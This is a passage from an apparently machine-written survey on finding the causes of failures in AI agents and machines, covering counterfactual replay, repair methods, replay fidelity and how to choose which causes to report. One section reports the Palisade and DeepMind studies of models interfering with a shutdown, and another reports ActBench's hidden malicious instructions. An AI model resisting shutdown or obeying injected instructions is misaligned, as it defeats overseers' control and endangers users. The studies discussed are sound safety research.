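| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| One | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

The first error added raises the chance of failure by 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21, and the second raises it by 1.00 − 0.30 = 0.70. Each error comes first in one order and second in the other, so each gets the average, (0.21 + 0.70)/2 = 0.455. The two shares add up to 0.91, which is the whole rise from 0.09 to 1. Shah's program, which estimates these values from random samples, gave 0.44 and 0.45 for the two errors and about zero for a third step that had no effect. Removing one error at a time while keeping the other would have given each error 0.70, or 1.40 in total.

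When two errors get equal credit for a failure, an engineer can't tell from the shares alone whether to fix one or both. The credit splits evenly if both errors are necessary for the failure, in which case fixing either one is enough. It also splits evenly if each error is sufficient by itself, as in overdetermination, and then both need fixing.

The calculation also has to redraw an earlier action while keeping a later one fixed. In the refund example, this could mean keeping the polite confirmation in a run where the agent never issued the refund. This combination is mathematically well defined, but a real agent might never produce it.

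Shah tested both methods only on small synthetic causal models with planted causes. This is a reasonable first test because a method that failed it would not be worth using. It does not measure how often the methods find the right step in a real agent's run, with dozens of steps and tools that have lasting effects. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools and leave such effects out.

### Inserting a corrected step

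Redrawing a decision helps only if the agent sometimes gets it right. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) instead ask a language model for up to three small corrections to each step of a failed run. If at least one correction turns the failure into a success, they count the step as causally responsible and keep the successful correction that changes the fewest words.

The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures, or 42.7%:

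| Tasks | Failures | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| School arithmetic | 330 | 173 (52.4%) |
| Short Python programs | 488 | 201 (41.2%) |
| Difficult web questions | 146 | 32 (21.9%) |
| Medical web research | 335 | 149 (44.5%) |

Bonagiri and colleagues ran the corrected version for only one of the four sets of tasks, the Python programs. For the other three, they had a model predict whether the corrected run would succeed, although an appendix to the paper describes the arithmetic runs as real. They checked 30 repairs by hand in each of the two sets of web tasks, which lowered the repair rates to 19.9% and 38.4%. The predictions were therefore mostly right, but they are still a model's opinion about what would have happened, which a replay is meant to replace.

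Changing a correct step can also rescue a run. Suppose an agent adds a column of figures correctly at step 2 and makes a mistake at step 5. If a correction to step 2 included the final answer, the run could succeed, and the method would then wrongly identify step 2 as the cause of the failure. This is a real risk because the model that wrote the corrections had access to the right answer, although it was instructed not to use it directly. When Bonagiri and colleagues hid the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on the difficult web questions and by 6 on the medical research. It hardly changed on the arithmetic and rose slightly on the programs.

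Accepting one success in three attempts is also a lenient test when the agent's later steps are random. An agent that would recover unaided 20% of the time will succeed at least once in three attempts 49% of the time, even if the corrections do nothing. Bonagiri and colleagues did not subtract the success rate of reruns without corrections.

The repair rate is a poor measure of how well CausalFlow finds causes. On the Python programs, telling the model to improve its whole answer repaired 80.3% of failures, about twice as many as CausalFlow, without identifying any step. On the arithmetic problems, CausalFlow required agents to log their work in a fixed format, which lowered their accuracy from 88.1% to 75.0%. The repairs then brought it back to 88.1%. The logging may well have caused some of the failures that were repaired.

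Luan and colleagues describe a rerun that passed even though the underlying problem remained. The task was to find how often it had snowed on New Year's Eve in Chicago over ten years. The web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the weather observations they needed. On one rerun, the agents correctly answered 30% but admitted relying on general historical patterns. The grader accepted the answer, although the agents still had no evidence for it.

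Luan and colleagues tested whether a targeted change repairs more failures than a random one. They let a run proceed until a monitor detected a symptom, such as an action that contradicted the plan, then replayed the run up to that point and added an instruction about the symptom. This repaired 20.15% of failures with one attempt, compared with 3.73% when they intervened at a random step without such evidence. Luck is unlikely to explain most of the difference. But they changed both the step and the specificity of the instruction, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

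### When the test settles nothing

In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) treat each diagnosis as a hypothesis to test with a rerun. They study teams in which a coordinating agent plans the work and instructs the other agents. A long run often contains several attempts with different plans, so they split the run at each new plan and look for a suspected error in each attempt. They then edit the plan or an instruction at that point and continue the run from there three times.

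The edited runs succeeded 17.6% of the time on each of two sets of research tasks, 27.5% on an easier set, and 49.0% on mathematics problems. The agents ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the rates matter less than how Ma and colleagues interpreted them. They count a hypothesis as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. If not, they check whether the agents followed the edit. When at least two runs followed it, they call the hypothesis partially validated if those runs also made substantial progress, and refuted if they made little or none. They call all other cases inconclusive.

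| Tasks | Hypotheses tested | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench research tasks | 72 | 11 | 3 | 10 | 48 |
| GAIA research tasks, all levels | 99 | 16 | 5 | 21 | 57 |
| GAIA research tasks, easiest level | 63 | 22 | 8 | 15 | 18 |

The inconclusive category is the most useful part of the design. In one case, an agent needed the references at the bottom of a web page. The edit was an instruction to jump to the end, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. The run failed again, but because the agent had not carried out the instruction, the failure did not show whether the diagnosis was right. After Ma and colleagues added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and improved the handling of PDF files, this case and two other inconclusive ones became solvable.

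A failed repair shows only that the change was not enough by itself, so calling the diagnosis "refuted" is sometimes too strong. The word fits one case, in which the diagnosis was that an agent had failed to open a file. The record showed that the agent had opened the file, and telling it to do so again did not help. But a faithful edit can also fail because the run contains a second error. In Case B, for example, repairing only the camera would have failed.

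Ma and colleagues' success rates also include any runs that would have recovered unaided. On one set of tasks, letting the agents criticise their final answer and try again repaired none of 26 failures, which is some evidence that luck was not the main reason for the successes. But those retries began at the end of the run, so they don't show how often unchanged reruns from the suspected step would succeed.

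Different edits could often repair the same failure. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the human labels in Who&When and judged 14 uncertain, often because the run contained several attempts that had each gone wrong in a different way.

### Faults that no agent step can explain

All these methods look for the cause among the agent's own steps. *CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) examines what happens when the fault lies elsewhere. In its simulation, an agent handles delayed payments for an online order. The payment goes through, but the agent never receives the confirmation and closes the case, so the customer gets nothing for the money.

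Sharma's simulation can restore any missing or delayed message and rerun the case with everything else unchanged. Sharma planted known causes in 545 cases. The cause was one or two faulty messages in 365 cases and the agent's decision in the other 180. A method that could change only the agent's steps identified the agent as the cause every time, so it wrongly attributed to the agent $114,383.40 in losses that came from the messages.

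The method never found a faulty message because its causal model had no variable for the messages. Sharma acknowledges that this is therefore not an experimental finding. The experiment measures how much leaving out the messages hurts the method's performance in one simulated business, where faulty messages are common by design.

Sharma says that *Causal Agent Replay* and *CausalFlow* share this restriction. This is slightly unfair to Shah, whose list of possible changes includes replacing a tool's result. An investigator could use that change to show the agent the confirmation it never received. But Shah's two methods for assigning credit only redraw the agent's decisions, so they would not include this change.

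A method that can restore messages may still miss the cause if it restores them one at a time. In 70 of the planted cases, either of two faults was enough to cause the loss, so repairing only one did not remove it. Searching for the smallest set of messages that removes the loss when repaired together solved all 70 cases, with an average of 2.3 replays per case, compared with 280.1 for calculating Shapley values. Such cases were rare when Sharma did not plant them, making up about 5.6% of the cases where messages caused a loss.

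In one case, the merchant lost $28.00 because one message went missing and another arrived out of order. Repairing either fault would have prevented the loss, so the Shapley value assigns $14.00 to each. The method restricted to agent steps produced the advice that the agent should have shipped the goods at the start. Shipping then would have avoided the loss, but the agent had no evidence yet that the customer had paid. The advice would also have been wrong in any similar case where the payment failed.

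Sharma's agents were fixed programs rather than language models, so each replay gave an exact answer. With a language model, each of the 2.3 replays would become several reruns.

### Blaming the agent's history

An investigator may suspect that an agent failed because of something it read or wrote earlier, such as an old mistake left in its notes. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) object that researchers usually support such claims by having someone read finished transcripts and label the failures. Labeling can't show whether something caused a failure or merely accompanied it.

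Pakhomov and Nijkamp show how this goes wrong with ActBench, a collection of tasks in which someone has hidden a malicious instruction where the agent will read it. They asked which hiding place led to the most unsafe behaviour. In 84.9% of the 9,199 runs where the attack worked, the instruction was in a response from an online service rather than in a local file, the agent's memory or the description of a tool. But 225 of the 266 tasks they could classify, or 84.6%, had the instruction in a service response to begin with. The 84.9% therefore reflects the make-up of the benchmark, and isn't evidence that agents trust online services too much.

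After adjustment for the kinds of attack and behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service responses. The 95% interval ran from 0.63 to 2.02, so the true effect could lie in either direction and the claim remained unsupported. Pakhomov and Nijkamp also compared only the runs where they could locate the agent's first contact with the instruction. Of these, 65.8% of the runs with local sources led to unsafe actions, compared with 58.5% of the service runs. But they could locate the contact in 97% of the service runs and only 69% of the others, so this comparison is unreliable too.

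Their proposed reporting standard would require an intervention. Anyone who claims that an agent failed because of something in its history should freeze a working state partway through the run, change only the history that the agent sees, and continue. They describe four kinds of change:

- **Repair the history.** Correct an earlier error in the agent's record, or replace the record with a correct one.
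- **Change the source.** Keep the words identical but attribute them to someone else, such as a user instead of the agent itself.
- **Use a harmless history of the same length.** This tests whether the content mattered or only the amount of text.
- **Insert an error.** Put a mistake or an outdated value where there was none.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers moved identical false claims from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. The model corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often after the move. The same approach could test the claim about ActBench, by moving one instruction from a service response to a local file and changing nothing else.

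Editing an agent's history without changing its environment estimates only the effect of what the agent is shown. Suppose an agent has deleted some files, and an investigator edits its record to say that it moved them. The agent will look for files that no longer exist, a situation that no real run would produce. To estimate the full effect of the deletion, the investigator needs to restart the agent from before the deletion or restore the files as well as edit the record.

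An explanation could also meet the standard without new reruns of the failure if it uses a method that someone has already validated on such reruns. This exception matters because few teams could rerun every failure dozens of times.

### Checking that the restored state is the same

The standard's other requirement is what Pakhomov and Nijkamp call a replay certificate, the measured rate at which restored runs agree with a separate reference run. They proposed it because a restored state can look identical to the original but behave differently.

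To test this, they saved 24 states in a simulated environment where either 5% or 20% of tool calls failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness. They restored each state five times and checked that every copy had the same digital fingerprint as the original. The five copies behaved identically to one another in all 24 states, but they diverged from the live run in 9 states at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one.

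The copies differed from the live run because of the random numbers that determined the tool failures. A computer generates a stream of such numbers from a starting value, the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers in the same order. The live run had already used some of the numbers when Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a state, but the saved state did not record how many, so every copy started again from the first one. The copies therefore had the same tool failures as one another, but not the same ones as the live run. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp also saved and restored the position in the stream, all 24 states matched the live run at both failure rates.

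To find this fault, an investigator has to compare the copies with the live run, or with a state rebuilt by repeating the recorded steps from the beginning, because comparing the copies with one another cannot reveal it. Repeating the steps also gave a match in all 24 states.

It is unclear how much such faults matter for ordinary diagnosis. The final grade never changed, because the script kept retrying each tool until it worked. A language model might respond to a failed tool by changing its plan, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not test this. A comparison between two groups is still fair if both start from the same faulty copy, but the result may not apply to the original failure, because the copy may describe a situation that the agent was never in.

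The claim determines how strict the certificate should be. Replays must match step by step to support a claim about exactly what would have happened in this run, but a claim about the chance of failure requires only that restored runs succeed and fail about as often as live ones. Step-by-step matching may be impossible for models that run on another company's servers. Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent a hosted model identical requests with the same seed, and none of the four pairs of replies they could compare matched, whereas all 34 pairs matched on a server they controlled.

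Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, carried out a larger check on 71 old failures in AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and web applications. They ran each agent's recorded commands again without a language model. They did this once with the recorded settings and once with the random number generator reset before every command. The number of failures they could reproduce depended on what had to match:

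| What had to match | Recorded settings | Generator reset each time |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test result | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test result | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test result only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Most of the gap in the first row came from trivial differences in the text that reported when a login would expire. If only the recorded commands matter, discarding those replays as failures would be wrong. But a live agent reads the printed text and might react to it.

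Liu and Lu also found a pair of replays that passed every check in the table but differed in a way no check covered. Repeated logins had produced the same access token each time in the first replay, but different tokens in the second. When Liu and Lu added a command to log out, it cancelled the token that later commands needed in the first replay, so those commands failed. In the second, it cancelled a different token, and the later commands worked. A replay can therefore be good enough for one continuation and misleading for another. The finding comes from one case in an old version of AppWorld, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

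Outside a simulation, the investigator controls even less. One replay by Luan and colleagues failed to match the original run because Wikipedia's server rejected a request it had answered the first time. In *Lost in Recovery* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer through its screen, small differences in timing could make a replay diverge from the original run, and the researchers retried it up to three times.

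### Self-preservation or unclear instructions?

Rerunning an agent with different instructions can also test whether a suspected motive explains its behaviour. In 2025, the safety organisation Palisade Research reported that some models interfered with a shutdown that would have stopped them from finishing a set of maths problems. One possible explanation was self-preservation. Another was that the models had conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it was unclear to them which took priority.

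Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested these explanations on Gemini 2.5 Pro by changing the instructions in a similar setting. The team counted anything other than immediate compliance as resistance, including harmless delays.

| Instructions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about a shutdown | 7% |
| Advance warning, with an instruction to allow it | 84% |
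| Allowing the shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| The shutdown comes only after the problems are finished | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs under each of the last three conditions. The team concluded that unclear instructions explained the resistance in this setting, and that the resistance was poor evidence for a drive to survive.

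Palisade's researchers replied that they had never claimed such a drive. They also thought the models resisted mainly to finish the task. But they had tried the instruction that gave the shutdown priority, and some models still resisted. They added that someone who searches long enough can find wording that removes almost any behaviour, so one successful wording is little evidence of what a model will do elsewhere. Their published paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Resistance depended on how clear and forceful the instruction was and on where it appeared. Models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, the part of the input where developers normally put their standing rules.

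Critics of the DeepMind team's interpretation argued that a model that resists shutdown to finish a task is still reasoning that a shutdown would get in its way. They said the same reasoning could arise with almost any goal, and that a clear instruction may outweigh it without removing it. The team accepted that the models might have a mild preference for avoiding shutdown, but thought the effect of the wording was too strong for this setting to reveal it.

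The rerun supports the team's causal claim, since clarifying the priority was enough to remove the resistance. It is weaker evidence against self-preservation as a cause, because the team told the model about its replacement only in runs where the instructions were already clear and compliance was complete. The threat could have shown an effect there only if it was strong enough to override a direct order. Adding the same threat to the condition with 84% compliance would be a more sensitive test, because even a mild preference for survival could lower that figure.

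## Choosing which causes to report

Careful testing often confirms more causes than a report can usefully contain. In Case B, the camera and the lidar missed the obstacle and the brakes had failed. An investigator could also list the dust on the lens, the leak in the brake line, the missed inspection and the person who left a box in the aisle. The writer must omit most of these causes, and the rule for choosing which to omit largely determines what readers will think went wrong.

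Some rules for choosing which causes to report use only the causal model and select a small set of factors. Others depend on what was unusual, what someone could change, or what the reader already knows.

### Sets that cause and sets that prevent

A set of faults is sufficient if repairing all the other faults would not have prevented the failure. Researchers often call a set necessary if repairing the faults in it would have prevented the failure, but "preventing set" is a clearer name because a failure can have several such sets, perhaps none of them indispensable.

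| | Sufficient for the collision | Repair would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Case A (brakes work) | {camera, lidar} | {camera} or {lidar} |
| Case B (brakes have failed) | {camera, lidar} or {brakes} | {camera, brakes} or {lidar, brakes} |

Confusing the two leads to bad repairs. The brake failure was sufficient for the collision in Case B, but repairing only the brakes would have left the cart unable to detect the obstacle. In Case A the mistake is merely wasteful, since an engineer would repair two sensors when one would do.

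For the cart, readers can work out either column from the other. A repair has to break up every sufficient set, so each preventing set contains at least one member of each sufficient set. This works because repairing one part of the cart never makes a collision more likely, but in some machines, repairing one part can make a failure more likely.

### Three kinds of minimality

Both kinds of set should be minimal, but that word has three meanings:

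- **No removable member.** Taking anything out of the set would stop it from doing its job. {camera, lidar} and {brakes} both qualify as sufficient sets in Case B.
- **Fewest members.** No other set that does the job is smaller. Only {brakes} qualifies.
- **Smallest change.** No other way of preventing the failure would alter the situation less. The two preventing sets in Case B have two members each, but wiping a lens is a smaller job than replacing a lidar.

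A set with no removable member can still be long, and it may be one of many. Choosing the set with the fewest members gives a shorter answer, but the count depends on how the modeller divided the machine into variables. Suppose the cart has two brakes, either of which could stop it, and both have failed. If the model has a variable for each brake, the two sufficient sets in Case B have two members each.

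Finding the smallest change requires a common scale for different kinds of problems, such as a dirty lens and a leaking pipe. Even on a common scale, changes can tie. The cube-stacking robot, for example, found two equally close settings and reported the one it tried first.

### Which obstacles made the car crash?

Elimelech and colleagues looked for small sufficient sets in the crashes of a simulated car. The car is steered by a neural network that uses lidar scans and was trained to reach the end of a track without hitting any of the round obstacles. A search program found 32 layouts in which the car crashed, eight each with 6, 9, 12 and 15 obstacles. An explanation of a crash is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces it when the researchers remove the other candidate obstacles.

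The explanation may include only obstacles that the car observed before it crashed, because an obstacle further down the track can't have influenced the crash. The causal model still includes those later obstacles, since the car might hit one if it takes a different line in a test run.

The test run must also end in the same type of crash, here a collision with the same obstacle. In one example, the researchers removed an obstacle and the car still crashed, but it hit something else, so the remaining obstacles did not explain the original crash.

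The simplest method is to try every combination of observed obstacles, which would take 32,768 runs for a car that had observed all 15. The median was only 1,152 runs, because most cars had observed fewer obstacles by the time they crashed.

A guided search tries the most promising obstacles first:

1. Remove random groups of obstacles and record which removals change the crash.
2. Give each obstacle a score of 1 divided by the size of the smallest such group that contains it. This is its degree of responsibility.
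3. Starting without any of the candidates, add them in order of score until the original crash recurs.
4. Search within the resulting set for a smaller one that also works.

The table gives medians, with 200 random removals in step 1.

| Obstacles on the track | Obstacles in the explanation | Obstacles left after step 3 | Runs, exhaustive search | Runs, guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 5 | 64 | 237 |
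| 9 | 2.5 | 6 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 7 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 7.5 | 1,152 | 399 |

The guided search always found an explanation of the smallest possible size, but it saved runs only on the more crowded tracks. With six obstacles, it took almost four times as many runs as an exhaustive search. Cutting the random removals to 100 did not always reduce the total. With 15 obstacles, the total rose to 1,261 runs, more than the exhaustive search took. Fewer removals produced a poorer ranking, which left 9.5 obstacles after step 3, and each extra obstacle doubles the work in step 4.

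An engineer can use a sufficient set to find the difficult part of the track or to build new test cases around the same three obstacles, but the set isn't a list of repairs. Elimelech and colleagues leave preventing sets for future work and suggest that they may explain failures better.

### Measuring how far an obstacle has to move

In the follow-up paper, Yaacov and colleagues describe a crash that removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 would have prevented. All five therefore have a responsibility of 1, the highest possible, but the only sufficient explanation is {7, 8, 9}.

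This could not happen with the cart. Removing obstacle 0 prevents the crash, although obstacle 0 belongs to no sufficient set. The reason must be that the car avoids the crash if the obstacles other than 7, 8 and 9 stay in place when obstacle 0 is removed, but crashes if they are removed too. So {7, 8, 9} is sufficient only on an otherwise empty track, and an engineer who saw only that set would not know that obstacle 0 mattered.

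To break the tie, Yaacov and colleagues let obstacles move instead of only disappearing. They define

responsibility = 1 / (1 + d),

where d is the size of the smallest change that involves the obstacle and alters the outcome. They estimated it from 200 random changes to the layout. The last column below follows from their figures.

| Obstacle | Responsibility by counting | Responsibility by distance | Change needed (d) |
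|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 1.78 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.38 | 1.63 |
| 7 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.52 |

The three obstacles in the explanation now rank highest. One illustrative crash is weak evidence, but a larger test also favoured ranking by distance. It covered 15 kinds of track in two driving simulators, with 100 crashes on each. Searches guided by distance consistently needed fewer runs than searches guided by counting. The distance ranking was also better at finding all the minimal explanations of a crash early. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.45 on one winding track with 12 obstacles, while the counting ranking scored 0.10. Both scored 0.41 on a straight track with 10 obstacles.

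The search uses the scores to decide which obstacles to try first, and a simulation then tests each proposed set. A bad ranking therefore slows the search but doesn't make the answer wrong, and a high score doesn't show that an obstacle belongs in the explanation.

The scores also depend on the distance measure. Yaacov and colleagues tried two. One adds up how far each obstacle moved, while the other compares the old and new layouts as patterns of points. If two identical obstacles swap places, the first gives a large distance and the second gives zero.

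Neither study could have found a defect in the controller. The same neural network drove the car in the original crash and in every test run on that layout, so comparing the runs could not show what the network contributed. The designers trained it to cope with obstacles wherever they were. They can't ensure that obstacles 7, 8 and 9 stay apart, so they will want to repair the network. To learn what it contributed, they would have to test a different controller on the same track or intervene inside this one.

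### Looking for faulty components

Consistency-based diagnosis, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter proposed in 1987, searches for broken parts instead of troublesome inputs. The engineer describes how each component behaves when it works, and usually assumes nothing about how it behaves when broken. If the observations contradict the assumption that everything works, something must be broken. A diagnosis is a set of components such that the contradiction disappears once the engineer stops assuming they work.

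Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, gives the example of a small circuit:

- The AND gate computes x = a and b.
- The OR gate computes d = x or c.

The inputs are a = 1, b = 0 and c = 1, so d should be 1, but it is 0. Suspecting only the AND gate doesn't resolve this contradiction, because with c = 1 a working OR gate would output 1 whatever x was. Suspecting the OR gate does resolve it, so {OR} is a diagnosis. {AND, OR} is also a diagnosis, but the AND gate can be removed from it.

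Suppose an investigator knows only that there was an obstacle in the aisle and the cart didn't stop. Two diagnoses explain this without including any unnecessary faults: {brakes} and {camera, lidar}. Engineers sometimes keep only the diagnoses with the fewest faults, which here means blaming the brakes. That would be wrong in Case A, where the brakes worked and both sensors missed the obstacle. Preferring the smallest diagnosis assumes that one fault is more likely than two. Testing the brakes would be a better way to decide.

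Bertossi proves that a component belongs to a minimal diagnosis exactly when it is an actual cause in a suitably constructed model. The outcome in that model is the contradiction between the engineer's assumptions and the observations. So the assumption "the brakes work" can be a cause of the contradiction even if the brakes didn't cause the collision. A diagnosis identifies faults that could account for the evidence, and someone still has to find out which of them occurred.

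The method would help little with the neural-network car. If a working controller is one that avoids every obstacle, then any crash yields the diagnosis {controller}, which is true but gives the engineer no new information. A better diagnosis would require dividing the network into parts and specifying what each should do, but nobody designed the network that way.

### Reporting what was abnormal

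People who are asked for "the cause" usually pick something unusual or improper. In *Cause and Norm*, Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) described to 3,422 participants a machine that short-circuits only if a red wire and a black wire touch the battery at the same time. Only the black wire is supposed to touch it, but one day both do. Each participant rated one of two statements from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). "The red wire caused it" averaged 4.9 and "the black wire caused it" averaged 2.7, although each wire's contact was a but-for cause. Among the philosophers who took part, the averages were 5.3 and 3.5.

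The meaning of such results is disputed. *Causation and norms of proper functioning* describes the view that "cause" may sometimes mean "is morally responsible for". This view is hard to reconcile with the result about the wires, because people don't hold wires morally responsible.

Hitchcock and Knobe think the habit is sensible. In their view, a causal model shows which factors someone could change to prevent an outcome, while people ordinarily pick out as causes the ones worth changing. Moving the red wire back where it belongs would also help prevent future short circuits, and it would leave the rest of the machine as its designers intended. Disconnecting the black wire would prevent this short circuit too, but the machine probably wouldn't run.

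Halpern and Hitchcock (2013) use this idea to rank causes in *Graded Causation and Defaults*. They grade each cause by the most normal imagined situation in which changing that cause prevents the outcome. For the red wire, that situation is a machine with only the black wire touching the battery, which is how the machine should be. For the black wire, it is a machine with only the red wire touching, which is wrong in two ways, so the red wire is the better cause. The same reasoning explains why people blame a fire on the match rather than the oxygen, except in a laboratory chamber that normally contains no oxygen.

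The ranking also narrows down which omissions to report as causes. The AI agent would not have destroyed the files if someone had locked the folder, made a backup or watched each step. On one view that Halpern and Hitchcock discuss, an omission counts as a cause only if there was some reason to expect the missing action. A missing confirmation step would then count if the company's rules required one, but the lack of a full-time human observer would not.

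"Normal" can mean either what usually happens or what should happen. Every lidar in the warehouse misses black boxes, so by the first meaning the lidar's miss in Case A was normal, and the report would mention only the dusty lens. By the second meaning, both misses were abnormal. As with foils, intended behaviour is the safer standard when every machine may share the fault. People also seem to favour the second meaning when they judge causes. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes an experiment in which administrative assistants were allowed to take pens but never did, while professors were forbidden to take them but always did. When one of each took a pen and the pens ran out, participants tended to name the professor as the cause.

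Selecting by abnormality also works badly when either of two factors would have been enough. If the machine short-circuited whenever any wire touched the battery, moving only the red wire would not prevent the short circuit. In two experiments on such cases by Icard and colleagues, participants rated a factor as less of a cause when it was abnormal than when it was normal. But reporting only the normal factor would be no better, since the abnormal one was also enough.

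A prominent abnormal cause can make people give less weight to the other causes. Halpern and Hitchcock report a study of a similar story, in which a professor and an assistant take the last pens. When only assistants were allowed to take pens, participants rated the professor 4.05 out of 7 as a cause and the assistant 2.51. When professors were allowed to as well, the professor's rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, although the assistant had done the same thing in both cases.

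A sentence acknowledging other causes may not correct this. In *Causation, Norms, and Omissions*, Clarke, Shepherd and colleagues described a collision between a driver who ran a red light and one who had a green light, and asked 587 people whether one driver's conduct was "one of the causes". The average rating was 5.96 for the driver with the red light and 3.30 for the driver with the green light. Telling participants that the collision had many causes made no detectable difference, even when they were also told that it would not have happened if the driver with the green light had stayed out of the intersection.

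Many philosophers object to this kind of selection altogether. David Lewis called the principles behind it "invidious discrimination" and wanted a theory of what makes something one of an event's causes. Halpern and Hitchcock keep norms out of the causal model's equations and apply them only when deciding which factors to call actual causes. They expect anyone who chooses norms or variables to defend the choice. An investigator can satisfy both sides by keeping the full model on file and stating what standard they used to shorten it.

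### Reporting what someone can change

Hitchcock and Knobe imagine a student who fails a test. The student would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, if gravity had suddenly weakened, or if the student had drunk less the night before. Only the last is worth thinking about, because it is the only one the student can act on.

By this rule, the right cause to report depends on the reader. A cleaner can wipe the lens, the warehouse manager can keep black boxes out of the aisle, and the manufacturer can fit a different lidar. Each of these changes would have prevented the collision in Case A, and telling each reader which one they can make is a good way to get them to act.

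But an easy change may only work around the fault. Hitchcock and Knobe illustrate this with a reviewer who rejects any paper that uses the word "and" more than three times on a page. The author could have satisfied that reviewer by deleting the extra "ands", but that would not help the next submission. Similarly, banning black boxes would not prevent a failure caused by a black suitcase in the aisle.

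The rule can also leave out a cause that nobody can currently do anything about. The lidar's blind spot helped cause the collision even if the lidar's maker has since gone out of business, and a buyer choosing the next fleet needs to know about it. The report should list it as a cause that has no repair yet.

### Reporting what the listener doesn't know

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, define an explanation relative to a listener. Let K be the set of contexts that the listener still considers possible, as in Miller's account. Then X = x explains φ to that listener if four conditions hold:

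- **EX1.** φ occurs in every context in K, because the listener already knows that it happened.
- **EX2.** In every context in K where X = x is true, it is a cause of φ or contains one.
- **EX3.** X has no removable member: no smaller part of it satisfies EX2.
- **EX4.** X = x is true in some contexts in K and false in others, so that it is news.

Suppose the warehouse manager knows how the cart works and that it collided, but not which parts failed. In Case A, the camera's miss was a cause of the collision, but "The camera missed the obstacle" is not an explanation for this manager. For all the manager knows, the lidar detected the obstacle and the brakes failed, in which case the camera's miss made no difference. "The camera and the lidar both missed it" is an explanation, because the cart would then collide whether or not the brakes worked.

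"The brakes failed" also qualifies, though it is false in Case A, because the basic definition covers anything that would explain the collision if it were true. Halpern and Pearl note that one can add a requirement that the explanation be true.

If the manager then learns that the brakes passed a test, only one context remains possible. The manager can work out that both sensors missed, and nothing else in this model needs explaining. A further explanation would need new variables, such as dust on the lens. Another listener may know the facts but not how the cart works. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) handles this case by treating the choice of model as one more unknown in the context.

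A short answer that is nearly always right may still be worth giving. Halpern and Pearl call it a partial explanation and define its goodness as the probability that X = x satisfies EX2, given that X = x is true. Imagine that the manager would expect the following in 100 such collisions:

| Statement | True in | A cause in | Goodness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera missed | 60 | 54 | 54/60 = 0.9 |
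| The camera and the lidar both missed | 54 | 54 | 54/54 = 1 |

The shorter statement is more likely to be true but a little less likely to explain the collision. Halpern and Pearl describe this tension between an explanation's probability and its goodness but don't say how to resolve it.

An explanation that leaves out what its intended listener knows can leave other readers uninformed. The fleet's engineers may already know that lidar struggles with black surfaces, so an explanation tailored to them would omit it. If the same document reaches the people who buy the lidars, they won't learn about the problem from it. A written report should therefore assume only what the least informed reader who has to act on it knows.

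Halpern and Pearl also point out that a new name can easily pass for an explanation. If a television sometimes loses its picture for unknown reasons, adding a variable for "the unknown reason" to the model creates an explanation where there was none. Similarly, "the controller glitched" explains a crash only if someone can detect the glitch by some means other than the crash itself.

### When several explanations are minimal

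A failure can have many minimal explanations. With ten factors, there can be up to 252, each a set of factors that contains none of the others. Before choosing among them, the investigator should ask whether they are competing guesses or are all true together.

Until someone inspects the cart, its two diagnoses, {brakes} and {camera, lidar}, are rival guesses. The report should give both, along with the test that would decide between them, rather than merge them into "a fault in the brakes or the sensors" and present that as the explanation. Halpern and Pearl exclude such either-or explanations from their definition, partly because the list of alternatives could grow to include every possible cause but one.

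In Case B, all three parts had failed, so both diagnoses are true. Here the report needs both for a different reason. If it gave only one, the other fault would go unfixed and could cause another collision.

If there are too many sets to list, a good place to start is any factor that appears in every sufficient set. In a machine like the cart, where repairs never do harm, repairing that factor alone would have prevented the failure. If no factor appears in every sufficient set, no single repair would have been enough. This shortcut is unreliable for the neural-network car, where removing an obstacle can make things worse, so the investigator has to test each factor by removing it and rerunning the simulation.

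After that, the report can describe one set in full. It should state whether the set is sufficient or preventing, which rule selected it, how many other sets the search found, and whether the search covered every combination. For Case B, two sentences would cover most of this: "The brake failure alone would have caused this collision, and so would the two missed detections. Preventing it would have required working brakes and at least one working sensor."

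## From causing a failure to being responsible for it

Readers of a report on Case B will ask whose fault the collision was. An investigator can use the causal model to calculate how much the collision depended on the camera, the lidar or the brakes. Deciding who should have acted differently also requires knowing what each party was required to do and what they knew at the time.

### Degrees of responsibility

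Halpern's definition of actual cause gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), add a number from 0 to 1:

degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the factor. Anything that isn't a cause gets 0.

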